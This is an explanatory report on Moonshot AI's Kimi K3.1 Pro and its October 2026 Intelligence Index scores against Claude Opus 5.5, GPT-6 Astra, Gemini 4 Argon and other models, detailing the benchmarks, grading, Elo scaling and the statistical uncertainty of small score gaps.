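# Kimi K3.1 Pro's benchmark results compared with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

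## The model, its rivals and the October 2026 ranking

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large language model, on October 23, 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. The version then in use, v4.3.2, combined ten tests. Artificial Analysis' page on the model, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, ranked it fourth out of 215.

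| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index v4.3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 56 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 44 |

The last row is Moonshot's previous model, included for comparison. Some early accounts overlooked the two models that scored 56. For example, the programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), placed Kimi behind only Opus 5.5. Le Fil IA's *Le modèle chinois Kimi K3.1 Pro rattrape peu à peu Claude Opus* (2026) correctly states that three models, from Anthropic and Meta, scored higher.

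Kimi K3.1 Pro's fourth place made more news because Moonshot had also promised to publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This would make it an open-weight model, which others can download and run. The six rivals in the table are proprietary and available only through their developers' products or interfaces. Willison said the result was the first time a "(soon-to-be) open weight model" had scored so high against the leading systems.

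A score on this index means little without its version number. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), a July article, gave Kimi K3 57 points on the version then in use. In October the same model scored 44 on v4.3.2. Moonshot had published K3's weights in the summer, so the model had not changed, but the tests had become harder. Something similar happened with K3.1 Pro within days, when Artificial Analysis released v5 of the index on October 27 and the model scored 46 on it.

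### What Moonshot built

Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training, across "hundreds of downstream domains". Post-training usually follows a first stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and it shapes what the model does with that knowledge. For K3.1 Pro, it consisted mainly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

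*Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on the Korean forum for the PyTorch programming library, reports that Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from an intermediate training stage. K3.1 Pro is therefore probably not the finished K3 with more reinforcement learning. The two models still share the same base, so the eleven-point gap between them on v4.3.2 of the index doesn't come from a larger network or from training a new model from scratch. This makes the gap a fairly clean measure of what later-stage training can add.

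TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, of which about 104 billion are active. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a given token (a word or a piece of one), so Kimi K3.1 Pro uses roughly one parameter in 27 for each token. It uses so few because it has a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many specialised blocks and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token.

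This reduces computation but not memory use, because the router may select any block next and all of them must stay loaded. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than a desktop computer's memory can hold. In practice, only people who can buy or rent a rack of specialised servers can run the model. Huawei has announced support for it on two of its own AI computing systems, according to TechNode.

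The model's context window, the amount of text it can consider in one request, is one million tokens, which Artificial Analysis equates with about 1,500 A4 pages. The model accepts text and images and produces text. Willison lists its three effort settings as low, medium and max. An effort setting controls how much a model reasons before and while it acts. A higher setting usually produces better answers but takes more time and tokens.

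### From interface to download

Moonshot had followed the same sequence with Kimi K3 three months earlier, launching the model first and releasing its weights later. K3 launched in mid-July 2026, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) appeared within hours. The company promised K3's weights by July 27 and delivered them, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*. Moonshot opened access to K3.1 Pro through its apps and programming interface on October 23, together with a faster variant called Highspeed. It released the weights on November 4 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

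For twelve days, people were discussing an open-weight model that nobody outside Moonshot could download. Artificial Analysis accurately labelled it "Proprietary model" on its model page at launch. In its announcement of the new index version (Artificial Analysis (2026)), it already counted Kimi as the top open-weight model, but noted "weights not yet released" and gave separate figures for the best models that people could download. Both of Kimi's scores, the 55 and the 46, date from those twelve days. They describe the model as Moonshot served it, and a copy hosted elsewhere could perform a little differently if it is set up differently.

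The proprietary label stopped being accurate once the weights were released. Artificial Analysis marks a downloadable model "Commercial Use Restricted" if its licence limits commercial use, and "Non-commercial" if the licence forbids it. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the company's own licence, named after the model, instead of a standard open-source one. Kimi K3 also had its own licence, which allows commercial use with restrictions, according to Artificial Analysis. The newer licence is probably similar, which would make K3.1 Pro "Commercial Use Restricted" too. A business that wants to sell a service built on the model should read the conditions first.

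### The six rivals

In July, Artificial Analysis compared Kimi K3 with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By late October, it listed newer versions of all four.

Three of the rivals are Claude models from the American company Anthropic, which sells them in tiers. Claude Opus 5.5, near the top of the range, led on v4.3.2. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is cheaper and one tier down, finished only two points behind. Claude Fable 5.1 belongs to a line that costs even more to run than Opus. Its predecessor, Fable 5, led Artificial Analysis's test of office work in July, well ahead of the Opus model of the time, but in the October ranking Fable 5.1 scored the lowest of the three.

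GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's highest-scoring model in the v5 results, above the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini 4 Argon is Google's. Muse Wonder Full comes from Meta. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, described Muse Wonder as new in October and listed it among the models that Kimi had dethroned. The claim that Kimi dethroned it conflicts with the Full version's score of 56 points and with Franzen's own table, which ranks Kimi fourth.

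Each of these models can run at several effort settings. In the v5 results, Artificial Analysis lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Astra at max and Argon at high, but gives no setting for Kimi. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on v5 at max effort, coincidentally the same as on v4.3.2, and 35 at low effort. That 23-point gap is much larger than the five points between first place and the group at 53. The ranking compares models at or near their most expensive settings, so someone who runs Opus 5.5 at low effort to save money gets much weaker performance than its first-place score indicates.

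### How the tests work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. The simplest kind resembles an exam. HLE-Diamond, for instance, has 1,000 difficult questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and the score is the percentage a model gets right.

In an agentic test, a model uses tools to take a sequence of actions instead of giving one answer. To fix a bug in a program, for example, it might start with a command to open a file. Software called the harness runs the command and returns the result, and the model issues its next command. This continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps, until the model signals that it has finished or runs out of time. The evaluator then checks the final state of the program. The harness determines which tools the model has and how much of a long output it receives, so the same model can score differently in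 two harnesses. Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, Stirrup, for several of its tests, but developers who publish their own results often use other harnesses.

Marking in agentic tests tends to be strict. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, a model passes a task only if its work passes every check, so a model that met nine checks out of ten on every task would score zero. High scores therefore depend on reliability over long stretches of work, and a modest difference in how often two models make mistakes can lead to a large difference in their scores.

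The tasks and answers of published tests end up on the internet and then in the training data of later models, which may reproduce solutions they could not work out. Evaluators guard against this with a private test set, whose tasks or answers they do not publish. This protection is good but not perfect, because to test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the tasks there and rely on the developer not to train on them.

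Language models' results also vary by chance, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The usual measure for tests marked right or wrong is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. When there are several runs, the evaluator averages them, so a task solved in two runs out of three counts as two thirds. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 132 tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, three times. Repeating the tasks reduces the effect of chance in individual attempts, but not in which tasks the test includes, and each task is worth about three quarters of a percentage point.

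Some work has no right answer. Two financial presentations may both be correct and one of them still clearly better. For tasks like this evaluators compare the work of two models side by side, pick a winner, and turn many such results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. If d is a model's rating minus its opponent's, then

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

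When the ratings are equal, d is zero and the formula gives 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

In the July results on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test of office work, Claude Fable 5 had an Elo rating of 1574 and Kimi K3 had 1543. The 31-point gap means that Fable 5 should win about 54% of comparisons with K3. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, had 816, so K3 should beat it more than 98% of the time. These percentages are somewhat theoretical, because Artificial Analysis bases part of the AA-Briefcase rating on a marking scheme and converts those marks into Elo through simulated contests.

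Franzen warns against comparing percentages, index points and Elo ratings. A 20-point gap means something different on each scale. A lead of 20 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of 53%, while a lead of 20 percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0 would mean solving 26 more of its 132 tasks. A model 20 index points behind the leader on v4.3.2 would rank well below Kimi K3.

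## How the Intelligence Index produces a score

Artificial Analysis combines percentages and Elo ratings in one number by converting each result to a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying it by a fixed weight, adding the products and multiplying the sum by 100. Version 4.3.2, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, has ten tests. Artificial Analysis published the weights in September with v4.3. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, v4.3.1 and v4.3.2 changed the judges and the Elo calculation but not the weights.

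| Test | What the model has to do | Grading | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for simulated business projects lasting several weeks | Rubric and pairwise comparison, with AI judges | 15% |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Produce work files for tasks from 44 occupations | Pairwise comparison, with AI judges | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across simulated business applications | Automatic checks | 5% |
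| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do software, science and operations work through a command line | Automatic tests | 10% |
| SciCode | Write Python code for scientific problems | Automatic tests | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Answer expert questions in mathematics, science and the humanities | AI model compares the answer with a key | 10% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | Rubric, with an AI judge | 10% |
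| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | Automatic checks | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or decline when unsure | AI model compares the answer with a key | 10% for accuracy, 5% for non-hallucination |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Answer questions that depend on about 100,000 tokens of documents | AI model compares the answer with a key | 5% |

### Grading

Programs alone grade four of the tests, which carry 35% of the weight. Terminal-Bench gives no partial credit, but AutomationBench-AA does. Its program first checks for guardrail violations, such as a change to a record that the agent should have left alone. One violation reduces the task's score to zero. Otherwise the score is the share of objectives completed. Because of partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% in September even though it completed every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of the tasks.

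For HLE, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna compares each answer with a reference answer. This is fairly easy for a language model, which only has to recognise whether two answers mean the same thing. For GDP.pdf, Luna judges whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric that experts wrote in advance. The 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total, and a model passes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about a quarter of the tasks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added the test in early September, Astra had the best score, 33.2%.

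AA-Omniscience produces two scores. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers incorrectly instead of declining. The Intelligence Index uses one minus this rate, so a model can gain index points by declining more often, even if its accuracy stays the same. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 51% for Kimi K3, which means that it gave wrong answers to about 28% of all the questions.

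AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, which together make up a quarter of the index's weight, depend on judges' preferences. For each pairwise comparison, Artificial Analysis picks Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge. AA-Briefcase also has a rubric, which older models from the same three companies apply. Artificial Analysis uses several judges because a language model may prefer work from its own family. Any remaining bias would probably disadvantage Kimi, since neither panel includes a Moonshot model.

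### From Elo ratings to index points

Judges also make mistakes, and since v4.3.2 the Elo calculation has allowed for them. Let p be the expected win rate from the ordinary Elo formula, and let η be the probability that a judge picks the submission that really is better. Then

share of comparisons won = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

For example, if the judge is right 90% of the time, a model with a 100-point lead wins 61% of comparisons instead of 64%. A calculation that assumed a perfect judge would then estimate the lead at 79 points. Artificial Analysis estimates η from earlier judgments. The correction changed the ratings but mostly preserved their order.

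The AA-Briefcase rating then goes through a simple conversion:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2500 count as 1. A rating of 1500 gives a score of 0.5. Every 100 Elo points add 0.05 to the score, or 0.75 index points at a weight of 15%. Artificial Analysis also scales the GDPval-AA rating, but gives no formula for it.

The index freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model is added, but the published Elo can change later as new models arrive. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model profiles, notes of v5 that an average recalculated from the published results can therefore differ from the official total. v4.3.2 used the same frozen rating.

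For the other tests, the conversion is a percentage written as a fraction. In September, Astra's 59.1% on Terminal-Bench contributed 5.9 points to its total and Claude Fable 5.1's 52.0% contributed 5.2, so a lead of about seven percentage points on the test became less than one index point. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, and both models finished on 53 despite their different strengths.

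Kimi K3.1 Pro's SciCode result was also unsettled at launch, when Artificial Analysis' model page marked it "Under review". SciCode has a weight of 10% in the index, so correcting that result by ten percentage points would move the model's total score of 55 by one point.

### How the index changed in 2026

Kimi K3 scored 57 in July on v4.1 of the index, which had nine tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced that version in June, with GDPval-AA at 20% of the weight, Terminal-Bench 2.1 at 16%, and τ³-Banking, a test of customer support at a financial company, at 14%. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the grading models, which raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely unchanged.

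Version 4.2, released on September 4, made larger changes. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Leading models scored so close to the maximum that the test could hardly separate them. Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and increased the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 18% under the June weights to 40%. It had held back changes to keep the index stable through several major launches, but decided that it could not wait for v5 because the leading models were improving so quickly.

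Version 4.3, which followed on September 7, replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ran it with a new harness, mini-SWE-agent. It also replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA. Zapier, the software company that created AutomationBench, keeps the 657 tasks private, so the private share rose again, to 45%.

According to Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 scored 44 on v4.3, the same as GLM-5.3, another open-weight model. Kimi K3 also scored 44 on v4.3.2, so the whole thirteen-point fall came between July and early September.

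Moving weight from an easy test to a hard one lowers every model's score. Suppose Kimi K3 scored 90% on GPQA Diamond and 25% on GDP.pdf. Moving GPQA's 6% of the weight to GDP.pdf would lower its index score by 3.9 points. Claude Fable 5 also fell, from 60 on v4.1 to 50 on v4.3, as did Claude Opus 5, from 63 on v4.1.1 to 51.

The scores didn't all fall by the same amount, however. Kimi K3 was three points behind Fable 5 on v4.1 and six behind on v4.3. Changing the tests widened the gap between two existing models by three points, which is as large as the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 on v4.3.2.

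### What a gap of two or three points means

Even with the same ten tests and weights, scores are uncertain because each test contains a limited number of tasks. Another set of tasks of the same kind and difficulty would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For a test in which a model solves a share p of n tasks, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

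About 95% of the time, a model's score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the score it would get on an unlimited supply of such tasks. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, uses this interval to avoid reading too much into small differences. A model that solves half of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks has a standard error of 6.2 percentage points, so its interval runs from about 38% to 62%. The same score on HLE's 2,158 questions has a standard error of 1.1 points.

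For a weighted average of several tests, the standard error is

SE of the index = √(sum of w² × SE²)

where w is a test's weight. The formula assumes that the errors on different tests are independent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the equal-weight version of it for a set of capability tests.

The following example uses the real v4.3.2 weights and assumes a score of 50% on every test, which gives the largest possible error. It treats the Elo tests as pass-or-fail. The task counts for GDPval-AA and SciCode are assumptions, as is the number of AA-Omniscience questions that count towards the hallucination rate.

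| Test | Tasks | Standard error on the test (percentage points) | Multiplied by weight (index points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | 5.2 | 0.79 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 | 0.62 |
| CritPt | 70 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| GDPval-AA | 200 (assumed) | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| SciCode | 300 (assumed) | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| AA-LCR | 100 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| HLE | 2,158 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
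| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 3,000 (assumed) | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The square root of the sum of the squares in the last column gives a standard error of 1.4 index points, or a 95% interval of about ±2.7. The top four rows account for 84% of the squared error but only 45% of the weight. Another hundred AA-Briefcase tasks would make the index noticeably more precise, while thousands more HLE or AA-Omniscience questions would hardly help.

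The real error could well be larger, because related tasks tend to succeed or fail together. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks but only four scenarios, and the tasks within a scenario share files and context, so a model that misunderstands one business may do badly on many of that scenario's tasks. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that accounts for this by adding the covariance between tasks in the same group. If the correlation within each AA-Briefcase scenario were 0.1 (again an assumption), the standard error of the whole index would rise from 1.4 to 1.8 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

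#### Tasks and repeated runs

The p(1 − p) in the formula combines two kinds of variation. If a model always solves half the tasks and always fails the other half, its score depends entirely on which tasks the test includes. If it has an even chance on every task, the choice of tasks doesn't matter and all the variation comes from chance between runs. Real models fall somewhere in between. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two parts, calling them data variance and prediction variance. With k runs of each task,

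SE = √((data variance + prediction variance / k) / n)

Repeated runs reduce only the variance between runs. If Terminal-Bench's total variance of 0.25 consisted of 0.15 from the tasks and 0.10 from the runs, one run would give a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. The three runs that Artificial Analysis uses would reduce it to 5.3, and even an unlimited number would leave 4.8. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with only 37 questions, variation between runs likewise contributed less uncertainty than the choice of questions.

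With the same assumed split on every test, and repeat runs only on Terminal-Bench, CritPt and GDP.pdf, random variation between runs gives the index a standard error of about 0.7 points for one model and 1.0 for the gap between two models. If Artificial Analysis ran the same tests again, a three-point gap would probably change a little but would seldom reverse.

#### Two models on the same tasks

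All models on the index do the same tasks. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores in a comparison, so much of the error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. This makes the standard error of the gap smaller than if the two models were tested on separate sets. In that case it would be √2 times the standard error of one model, or about 2.0 index points.

An invented Terminal-Bench result makes this concrete. Of the 66 tasks, models A and B both solve 30 and both fail 20. A alone solves ten and B alone solves six, so A leads by 6 percentage points. The 50 tasks with the same outcome contribute nothing to the lead. Miller's paired formula uses only the difference on each task, d, and the average difference, D:

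SE of the gap = √(sum of (d − D)² / (n(n − 1)))

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to more than two models. Here, the standard error of A's lead is 6.1 percentage points with this method, compared with 8.6 for separate sets of tasks. The lead is still no larger than its standard error.

The correlation between the two models' results in this example is about 0.5. If it were the same on every test in the index, the standard error of an index gap would fall from 2.0 points to 1.4. Two equally good models would then differ by at least three points about 3% of the time and by at least two points about 15% of the time. With the larger error from related AA-Briefcase tasks, these figures rise to about 10% and 27%. Opus 5.5's three-point lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore fairly good evidence that Opus 5.5 is better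 on this mix of tests. Kimi's two-point lead over Astra and Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence, and its one-point deficit to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full is weaker still.

Rounding makes small gaps even less precise. A published score of 55 can be anything from 54.5 to 55.5, so a published gap of two points can be anywhere between one and three, and a gap of one can be almost zero.

Artificial Analysis publishes 95% confidence intervals for its Elo ratings, but they cover only part of this uncertainty. For GDPval-AA, it calculates them from the pairwise comparisons, using a method called the sandwich estimator. For a similar rating in its video-design test, Code2Video-AA, it says the intervals reflect the sampling of comparisons but not variation between tasks or between repeated runs. The GDPval-AA intervals probably have the same limits. More comparisons of the same submissions would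 narrow them, even if the choice of tasks happened to favor some models.

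## Office work, knowledge and science tests run by Artificial Analysis

Claude Opus 5.5 scored three points higher overall than Kimi K3.1 Pro on v4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index. Kimi did slightly better than Claude at operating office software and answering questions about long documents, but clearly worse on expert questions. Franzen reported most of the results below when Kimi K3.1 Pro launched. Kimi K3's GDP.pdf score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) vs. Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning)*, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores date from September, when Artificial Analysis added those tests to the index.

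| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2.1 (Elo) | 1,534 | 1,846 | 1,866 | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | 58% | 73% | 70% | 68.5% |
| GDP.pdf | 22% | 31% | 26% | 33.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 47% | 52% | 61% | – |
| CritPt | 23% | 25% | 32% | – |
| SciCode | 59% | 61% | – | – |

### Office work

GDPval-AA has 220 office assignments, such as preparing a presentation or an analysis. The model works in the Stirrup harness, where it can run code and browse the web (Artificial Analysis, April 2026). In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the limit from 100 turns to 250 to allow longer work. An AI judge compares the files the model submits with another model's files for the same assignment.

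Kimi K3.1 Pro's rating of 1,846 put it third, behind Opus 5.5 at 1,866 and Muse Wonder Full at 1,857. At 20 points behind Opus, Kimi should win about 47% of their comparisons. If judges compared the two models once on each of the 220 assignments, Kimi would win about 104, six fewer than in an even match. That gap is smaller than the count's standard error of about seven, so the two models are practically tied on this test. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over Kimi K3 is much larger, at 312 points, which gives an expected win rate of 86%, or about six wins for every loss.

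These ratings are only comparable within one version of the test. Artificial Analysis rated Kimi K3 at 1,668 in July and 1,534 in October, although the model had not changed. In June the scale put human performance at 1,000, but Artificial Analysis re-anchored it in September. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1,846 is therefore not an 846-point lead over human professionals, which would imply beating them 99% of the time.

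AutomationBench-AA covers more routine work, in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Zendesk. In an invented example, the agent would find every customer with an overdue invoice, open a support ticket for each one and post the list in a team channel. The agent has to discover which commands each application accepts and send them in the right form, instead of clicking through the applications as a person would. It gets one attempt at each task, with a limit of 50 turns.

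Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides the final checks into objectives, which the agent must make true, and guardrails, which start true and must stay true. If the invented task had four objectives and the agent completed three, it would score 75%, or zero if it also broke a guardrail by closing an unrelated ticket.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score in the table, 73%, but it leads Claude Opus 5.5 by only three percentage points. With 657 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, so a three-point gap could be due to chance, even if both models tend to fail the same tasks. The 15-point gain over Kimi K3 is too large to be due to chance. Models complete whole workflows much less often than these scores suggest. In September, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, completed every objective without a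 violation in only 28.3% of the tasks.

AA-Briefcase has the largest weight in the index, 15%, and of all the tests is the most like a real project. Each of its four scenarios is a business problem that unfolds over several weeks, with two to five tasks a week. The agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files, including chat exports, interview transcripts, spreadsheets and board papers. It has no internet access, can take up to 500 turns and can give up if it judges a task impossible.

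The weeks are only loosely connected, because the agent does each task in a separate run and doesn't see what it submitted earlier. For later weeks, it may get versions of the earlier documents that are the same for every model. This makes the comparison fairer, because a mistake in the first week doesn't ruin the second, but it also removes one of the hard parts of a long project, which is dealing with the consequences of earlier decisions.

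The rating depends on how many rubric checks the work passes, how good its analysis is and how professional it looks. The rubric judge sees the submitted work but not the source files, so it can check whether a report cites a specific document but not whether the citation is accurate.

Kimi K3 was already strong on AA-Briefcase in July. Artificial Analysis reported that it passed 51% of the rubric checks, against 56% for Claude Fable 5, and that its analysis rating of 1754 was slightly above Fable's 1744. It was weaker on presentation, scoring 1471 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 1660. With a gap that size, judges would prefer Kimi K3's presentation to Sol's only about a quarter of the time. Kimi K3's overall rating on the current version, v1.1, is 1501. Franzen's account of the K3.1 Pro launch doesn't mention AA-Briefcase, but K3.1 Pro's total score limits how much it can have improved on the test.

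### Long documents

GDP.pdf tests reading rather than tool use. The model receives the text of a long professional document in a single message, with images of the pages if it accepts images, and must answer a question about it. The evidence may be spread over tables, charts and footnotes, or the answer may depend on an easily missed exclusion. The 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages in total, and Artificial Analysis currently gives each model five attempts at every task.

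A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, so small differences in reliability have a large effect on the score. If every task had the average number of criteria, about 13, and a model were equally likely to meet each one, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 31% would correspond to meeting 91% of the criteria. Opus 5.5's 26% would correspond to 90%, and Kimi K3's 22% to 89%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's five-point lead over Opus 5.5 could come from meeting one more criterion in every hundred. The lead is also about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be luck.

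The results are very different on *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work from Surge AI, which also created GDP.pdf. Opus 5.5 scored 45.6%, Astra 31.1%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 16.7%, Gemini 4 Argon 16.1% and Kimi K3 12.2%. The test is not part of the Intelligence Index, but it matters more than a narrow lead on GDP.pdf for anyone who wants to use Kimi for tax work.

Kimi K3 scored 89% on AA-LCR, the other long-document test in the index, so K3.1 Pro could have gained only about half an index point from it, even with a perfect score.

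### Knowledge and science

Opus 5.5's clearest advantage is on Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 52%. The test has 2,158 questions, so Opus answered about 190 more correctly, far too many to be due to chance. Kimi's five-point gain over K3, just over 100 questions, is probably also real.

CritPt is much less precise because it has only 70 physics problems. Opus's lead of 32% to 25% amounts to about five problems. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gain of two percentage points over K3 amounts to between one and two, which is not evidence of improvement by itself. The gain on SciCode, from 59% to 61%, is equally small.

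The "Under review" label on SciCode probably refers to the test rather than Kimi's result, because both SciCode and CritPt also have that label in the comparison of Kimi K3 with Kimi K2.5. In v5 of the index, Artificial Analysis dropped SciCode and replaced CritPt with a revised version.

For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. A model that answers 46% of the questions correctly, as Kimi K3 did in July, would score 46 if it declined all the others and −8 if it got them all wrong. Kimi K3 scored 20, about halfway between the two, and the older Kimi K2.5 scored −7.

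K3.1 Pro has the same base model as K3, so it probably doesn't store many more facts. Post-training could still have made it more likely to decline to answer instead of guessing. Each drop of ten percentage points in the hallucination rate adds half a point to the index.

### Where the eleven points came from

Each test's contribution to the rise from 44 to 55 is its change multiplied by its weight. For GDPval-AA, the Elo score must first be converted to index points. Artificial Analysis plots the test on the same scale as AA-Briefcase, (Elo − 500) / 2000, and the index appears to use that scale too. With this conversion, Kimi K3's results on all ten tests, including its July figures for AA-Omniscience, give an index score of about 43.5. That is consistent with its published score of 44, given that Artificial Analysis rounds most of the results to whole percentages.

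| Test | Weight | Change from K3 to K3.1 Pro | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | +54 percentage points | 5.40 |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | +312 Elo | 1.56 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | +9 percentage points | 0.90 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | +15 percentage points | 0.75 |
| HLE | 10% | +5 percentage points | 0.50 |
| CritPt | 10% | +2 percentage points | 0.20 |
| SciCode | 10% | +2 percentage points | 0.20 |
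| These seven tests | 65% | | 9.51 |

Terminal-Bench accounts for about half of the gain. If Kimi had stayed at 13% on that test and still improved on all the others, it would have scored about 50, behind Astra and Gemini 4 Argon instead of ahead of them.

Part of this improvement came from fixing an unusual weakness. Kimi K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.9% despite being only three points ahead on the overall index. But Kimi K3 was behind in other areas too. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular fields, several of which contain no coding tests. In its *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3*, Astra led by 55 to 47 in finance and accounting and by 59 to 49 in legal work. GDPval-AA, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA count towards both of those indexes, and K3.1 Pro's improvements on the three tests added 3.2 points to its Intelligence Index score.

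About 1.5 of the eleven points remain for AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR, which together have 35% of the weight. Because of rounding, the remainder could be anywhere from about zero to three points. If all 1.5 came from AA-Briefcase, Kimi's rating on it would have risen by 200 Elo points, to about 1700, which is a substantial rise but smaller than the one on GDPval-AA. If some came from AA-Omniscience, the rise on AA-Briefcase would be smaller still.

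The same arithmetic explains part of Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. Opus gains 0.9 index points on HLE, 0.7 on CritPt and 0.1 on GDPval-AA, while Kimi gains 0.5 on GDP.pdf and 0.15 on AutomationBench-AA. This puts Opus about one point ahead on these five tests. The other two points of its lead can't come from Terminal-Bench, where Kimi's 67% was the leading result according to Franzen, so they must come mostly from SciCode, AA-LCR, AA-Omniscience and AA-Briefcase.

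Some of Opus 5.5's lead probably comes from AA-Briefcase, since Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 held the top two places on it in September. But Opus 5.5 would need to lead by about 270 Elo points on that test to gain two index points from it alone, so it is probably ahead on at least one of the other three tests too.

### What reinforcement learning may have changed

Kimi improved most on tests that involve long sequences of actions and least on those that ask for a single difficult answer, which is roughly what one would expect from Moonshot's training method. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a program can often score a terminal task or an office workflow by inspecting the result. Moonshot AI says it improved the sandboxes where the model practises and built a shared system for checking the quality of practice tasks. With enough practice, a model can learn to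 recover from a failed command, check its work and finish within the time limit.

Learning new facts this way is harder. HLE questions have definite answers, so Moonshot could train on similar ones, but a model that lacks the necessary knowledge will rarely produce a correct answer for the training to reinforce. That may be why Kimi gained only five percentage points on HLE.

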